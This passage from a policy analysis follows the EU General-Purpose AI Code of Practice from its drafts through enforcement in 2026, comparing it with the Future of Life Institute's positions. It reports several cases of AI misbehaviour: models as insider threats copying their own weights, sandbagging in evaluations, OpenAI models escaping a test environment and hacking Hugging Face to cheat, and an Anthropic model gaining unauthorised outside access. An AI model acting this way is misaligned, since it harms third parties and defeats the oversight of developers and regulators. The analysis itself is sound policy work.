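The standard for security was firmer. The second draft required companies to protect unreleased model weights at "SL3", a level defined by the research organisation RAND to withstand well-resourced attackers without state backing. The draft also listed many specific measures. After complaints that these were too prescriptive, the chairs kept the SL3 goal but turned the measures into examples. They also added AI models themselves to the insider threats that a company must guard against, in case a model tried to copy out its own weights or sabotage the company's work. This addition, at least, fits FLI's concern about autonomous replication well.

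### Internal governance

All three drafts made senior managers and the board responsible for systemic risk. They differed more on how often a company had to check its own conduct and how much outsiders would learn about it.

The first draft required an annual assessment of whether the framework was adequate and whether the company was following it. In December the chairs increased the adequacy check to every six months and added an adherence check six months after each model's release. Providers in particular complained of paperwork, and the third draft returned to an annual adequacy check, or an earlier one after a material change. It also removed the separate adherence check, though companies still had to cover adherence in updated model reports. A company whose model had not changed enough to need an updated report could therefore go a long time without telling the AI Office whether it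 had followed its own framework.

The third draft also weakened the commitment to publish. The first two drafts committed providers to publishing their frameworks and model reports, with sensitive passages removed. Under the third, they had to publish only where this was necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The chairs explained the change as closer alignment with the Act, but it was a loss for anyone who wanted to hold companies to a public plan.

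Incident reporting rules, by contrast, became stricter. The first two drafts repeated the Act's phrase "without undue delay". The third gave providers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach or theft of model weights, ten for grave physical harm to a person, and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to property. Providers would also keep the records for at least 36 months instead of 12. Respondents broadly agreed that incident reporting was important, which probably made it easier for the chairs to be strict.

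The first draft's whistleblower protections required providers to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, if one existed. By March, providers also had to promise not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks. The chairs wanted this promise partly because respondents had pointed out that the EU's whistleblowing directive did not cover providers with fewer than 50 employees.

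### Review of the Code

The first two drafts had no section on updating the Code, only a general statement that the AI Office would review it regularly. In the third draft, the chairs added an appendix of non-binding recommendations to the AI Office on how to update the Code.

The chairs recommended a full review of the Code every two years. Between reviews, the AI Office could issue guidance on how to interpret the Code as methods and standards improved. The chairs also wanted a faster procedure for emergency updates when there was an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm. The AI Office would check afterwards whether an emergency update had been necessary.

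Two years is a long interval between reviews of AI rules. The chairs expected new generations of models from 2025 on, so by the first review the Code could apply to models quite unlike those its drafters had tested or read about. Guidance could fill some of the gap, but only by interpreting existing commitments. The emergency procedure was a sensible answer with a serious limitation. The preamble still required signatories to sign any update, so a company could decline an emergency rule even if its own model had prompted it.

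## The final Code compared with what FLI wanted

The final Code of 10 July 2025 has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the third chapter, Safety and Security, for models with systemic risk (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties.

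### How the chapter works

A provider first writes a safety and security framework, which must define its risk tiers and the safeguards needed at each tier, and state when it expects to build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The provider must confirm the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Every year, or sooner if something important changes, the provider checks whether the framework is still adequate and whether it has followed it.

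Before release, the provider identifies the model's risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

The provider has some discretion over which risks to include, but it must always identify "the specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four as loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The third draft had the same four, so discrimination stayed off the mandatory list.

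For each risk, the provider runs evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. It then estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

Independent external evaluators must also test the model before release, with two exceptions in Appendix 3.5. A provider can skip this if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In both cases, it must justify the omission to the AI Office. After release, the provider must give evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, "unless the model is considered a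 similarly safe or safer model".

The company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable. It compares the results with its own tiers, adds a safety margin for errors in the tests or safeguards, and "will only proceed" if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, and reassess it before going ahead.

The final Code leaves the choice of safeguards largely to providers, but the safeguards must hold up against people who try to defeat them. Examples include filtering training data and limiting access to vetted users. The rules on theft of model weights are looser than in the third draft, which required providers to meet the SL3 level. Providers now define their own security goal, which must cover insiders and attackers without state backing. A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than one that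 anyone can already download.

The provider explains its decision in a model report, which includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the conditions under which the provider's safety argument would fail. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release. It can accept a short interim version first and wait up to 15 business days for the rest, so the public may have been using the model for three weeks before the full report arrives. Providers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed. The third draft had dropped this six-month cycle.

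As in the third draft, a company must first report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. The ten-day deadline now applies to deaths, and the 15-day one covers serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights law as well as damage to property or the environment. The company must file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keep its records for at least five years.

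### How closely the Code matches

FLI's response to the consultation is not public, so the table uses FLI's other statements, including its recommendations for the Paris summit. "Absent" means that the Code does not require what FLI wanted, even if a provider could choose to do it.

| Topic | What FLI wanted | Final Code | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomy | Red lines on autonomous replication, power seeking and deception (summit recommendations, February 2025) | Providers always assess loss of control but set their own limits | Absent |
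| Risk identification and assessment | Certification by accredited auditors before release (position paper, July 2023) | No outside approval | Absent |
| Risk identification and assessment | Independent third-party verification (summit recommendations, February 2025) | External evaluation by default, with two exceptions | Partial |
| Risk identification and assessment | Access to models for vetted researchers (position paper, July 2023) | Free access for chosen evaluators after release, unless the model is similarly safe or safer | Partial |
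| Technical mitigation | Rules that match the Seoul commitments (summit recommendations, February 2025) | Risk tiers, planned safeguards and a duty not to proceed if risk is unacceptable | Full |
| Internal governance | A published safety plan that binds the company (support for SB 1047, 2024) | The AI Office sees the full framework; the public gets a summary where necessary | Partial |
| Internal governance | Know-your-customer checks (position paper, July 2023) | Vetting users is an optional safeguard | Absent |
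| Review of the Code | Expert alerts by simple majority (comments on the scientific panel, November 2024) | Providers consider information from the panel; no rule on alerts | Impossible to judge |

The rating for red lines is debatable. Tiers for the four specified risks must be measurable and based on capabilities, so a company could treat one as a red line, for example by never releasing a model that can copy itself to other computers unaided. But a competitor could release a model with the same ability if it judged its safeguards good enough, which a real red line would not allow.

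Third-party verification was harder to rate because FLI's phrase was loose. If it meant only that outsiders should test the most capable models, the Code comes close to a full match. As in the third draft, the exception for similarly safe models would rarely cover a company's most advanced model. But external evaluators only test the model, and the company doesn't need their approval for its tiers or its decision to release. An evaluator could find that a model is very good at hacking, and the company could still reply that its threshold was higher. FLI's 2023 paper suggests that it wanted outsiders to have more power than this, so "partial" seems fairer.

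The Code fully matches what FLI wanted on the Seoul commitments, but this is the least demanding item in the table because companies had already made these promises. The Code goes somewhat further by adding the safety margin and giving the AI Office the company's reasoning, but companies still set their own thresholds.

We can't rate how the Code will be reviewed against what FLI wanted, because FLI's comments concerned a different procedure. The chairs recommended regular reviews in the third draft, and in July 2025 they were still asking the Commission to present a procedure for those reviews.

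### Whether a match shows influence

Where the Code matches FLI's position, the match is weak evidence of influence if many others wanted the same thing. Companies had been writing safety frameworks before the drafting began, and the drafters could use the Seoul commitments as a template. The Code would probably have had risk tiers and a duty to hold back dangerous models even if FLI had not responded to the consultation.

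Other organisations also tried to shape the text. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, contributed to all four working groups and said that the final Code reflected most of its recommendations. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, commented on the rules for models with systemic risk in its Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), dated 27 November. With so many contributors, requests probably overlapped, and the drafters may simply have favoured ideas with broad support.

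Better evidence of FLI's influence would be a request that only FLI had made and that appeared in the next draft. The closest example is power seeking, which the third draft listed as a source of risk about five weeks after FLI's final summit recommendations. But AI safety researchers had used the term for years, and several of them helped draft the Code. FLI's more distinctive demands, for certification and red lines, did not succeed.

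Personal connections are weak evidence that FLI influenced the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of FLI's survey of mitigation measures, became a vice-chair during the drafting, but the survey paper describes the two roles as unrelated. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists him as vice-chair for the transparency chapter, not as one of the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the Safety and Security chapter, is a more relevant connection because he had signed FLI's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. But he had formed his own views on AI risk without needing FLI's consultation response.

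FLI may still have had some effect by adding to the number of respondents who wanted outside testing, since the second draft had nearly made external assessment optional and the third restored it. The chairs' notes don't show how much FLI's support mattered.

### Who signed

On 30 July 2025 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing the Code and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way.

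Meta's refusal to sign shows the limits of a voluntary code, but it matters less in practice than it appears to, because Meta must still meet the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act.

### What FLI still wanted in 2026

FLI's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the final text neutrally. FLI's later comments on enforcement give a better idea of what it thought was missing. In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules on how it would evaluate models and conduct proceedings against providers. FLI responded on 10 April with *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), which sets out five points of support and seven requests.

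FLI was pleased that the Commission's evaluators could inspect model weights and get any level of access that a provider's own employees have. It also supported letting the Commission require providers to turn off logging that could track the tests, since a company that watched them could adjust its model. As evidence that shallow access is not enough, FLI cited METR, an evaluation organisation that had tested OpenAI's o3 model and warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by the model).

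Several of FLI's requests would strengthen these evaluations. It wanted longer tests for riskier models and explicit access to models both with and without their safeguards. The Code already gives external evaluators a version with few safeguards after release, so FLI was partly asking for the regulator to be guaranteed the same access. It also wanted the Commission to publish summaries of its findings and let civil society groups submit evidence during proceedings.

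FLI's most detailed request was about evaluators' independence. FLI wanted evaluators to have no current ties to any provider and to publish their interests from the past three years. Until August 2028, past industry jobs would not count against them, because so few people are qualified. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude a candidate. Evaluators would also have to wait 12 months after an appointment before joining a provider.

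This is a sensible attempt to deal with the shortage, but until 2028 someone could leave a company and evaluate its model soon afterwards. The one-year wait could also put off the people FLI hoped to attract, since most of the well-paid jobs in their field are at the companies they would be barred from joining.

FLI's other requests were meant to make enforcement quicker and safer to start. FLI wanted the Commission to be able to impose interim measures at any stage, including on models already on the market, and to have clear rules for repeated fines while a violation continues. It also wanted the Commission to protect the identity of businesses that complain about a provider they depend on, because the provider could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access.

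### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Fines can reach 3% of a provider's global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028 (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). It did not delay enforcement for general-purpose models.

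The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit, but the evaluation unit had 36. A team that small will have to rely heavily on what companies report about themselves.

It also had a serious case almost immediately, because in July two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier report that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the post.

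On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then the Office had also set up channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. The chairs had recommended the latter. In September a Commission spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

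In October the Commission disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor use of their models. The requests concerned the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

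Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Code is clearer on one point, because its signatories agreed to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development. But a voluntary code can't extend the Commission's legal powers, so their commitment may not settle the dispute.

In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The same issue of FLI's newsletter covered an open letter from other civil society groups, who wanted full enforcement of the Code and more capacity to check companies' claims about their computing power and test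 results. This resembles FLI's long-standing argument for outside verification, but is aimed at the regulator as well as the companies.

By 6 December the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could open formal investigations as early as that month.
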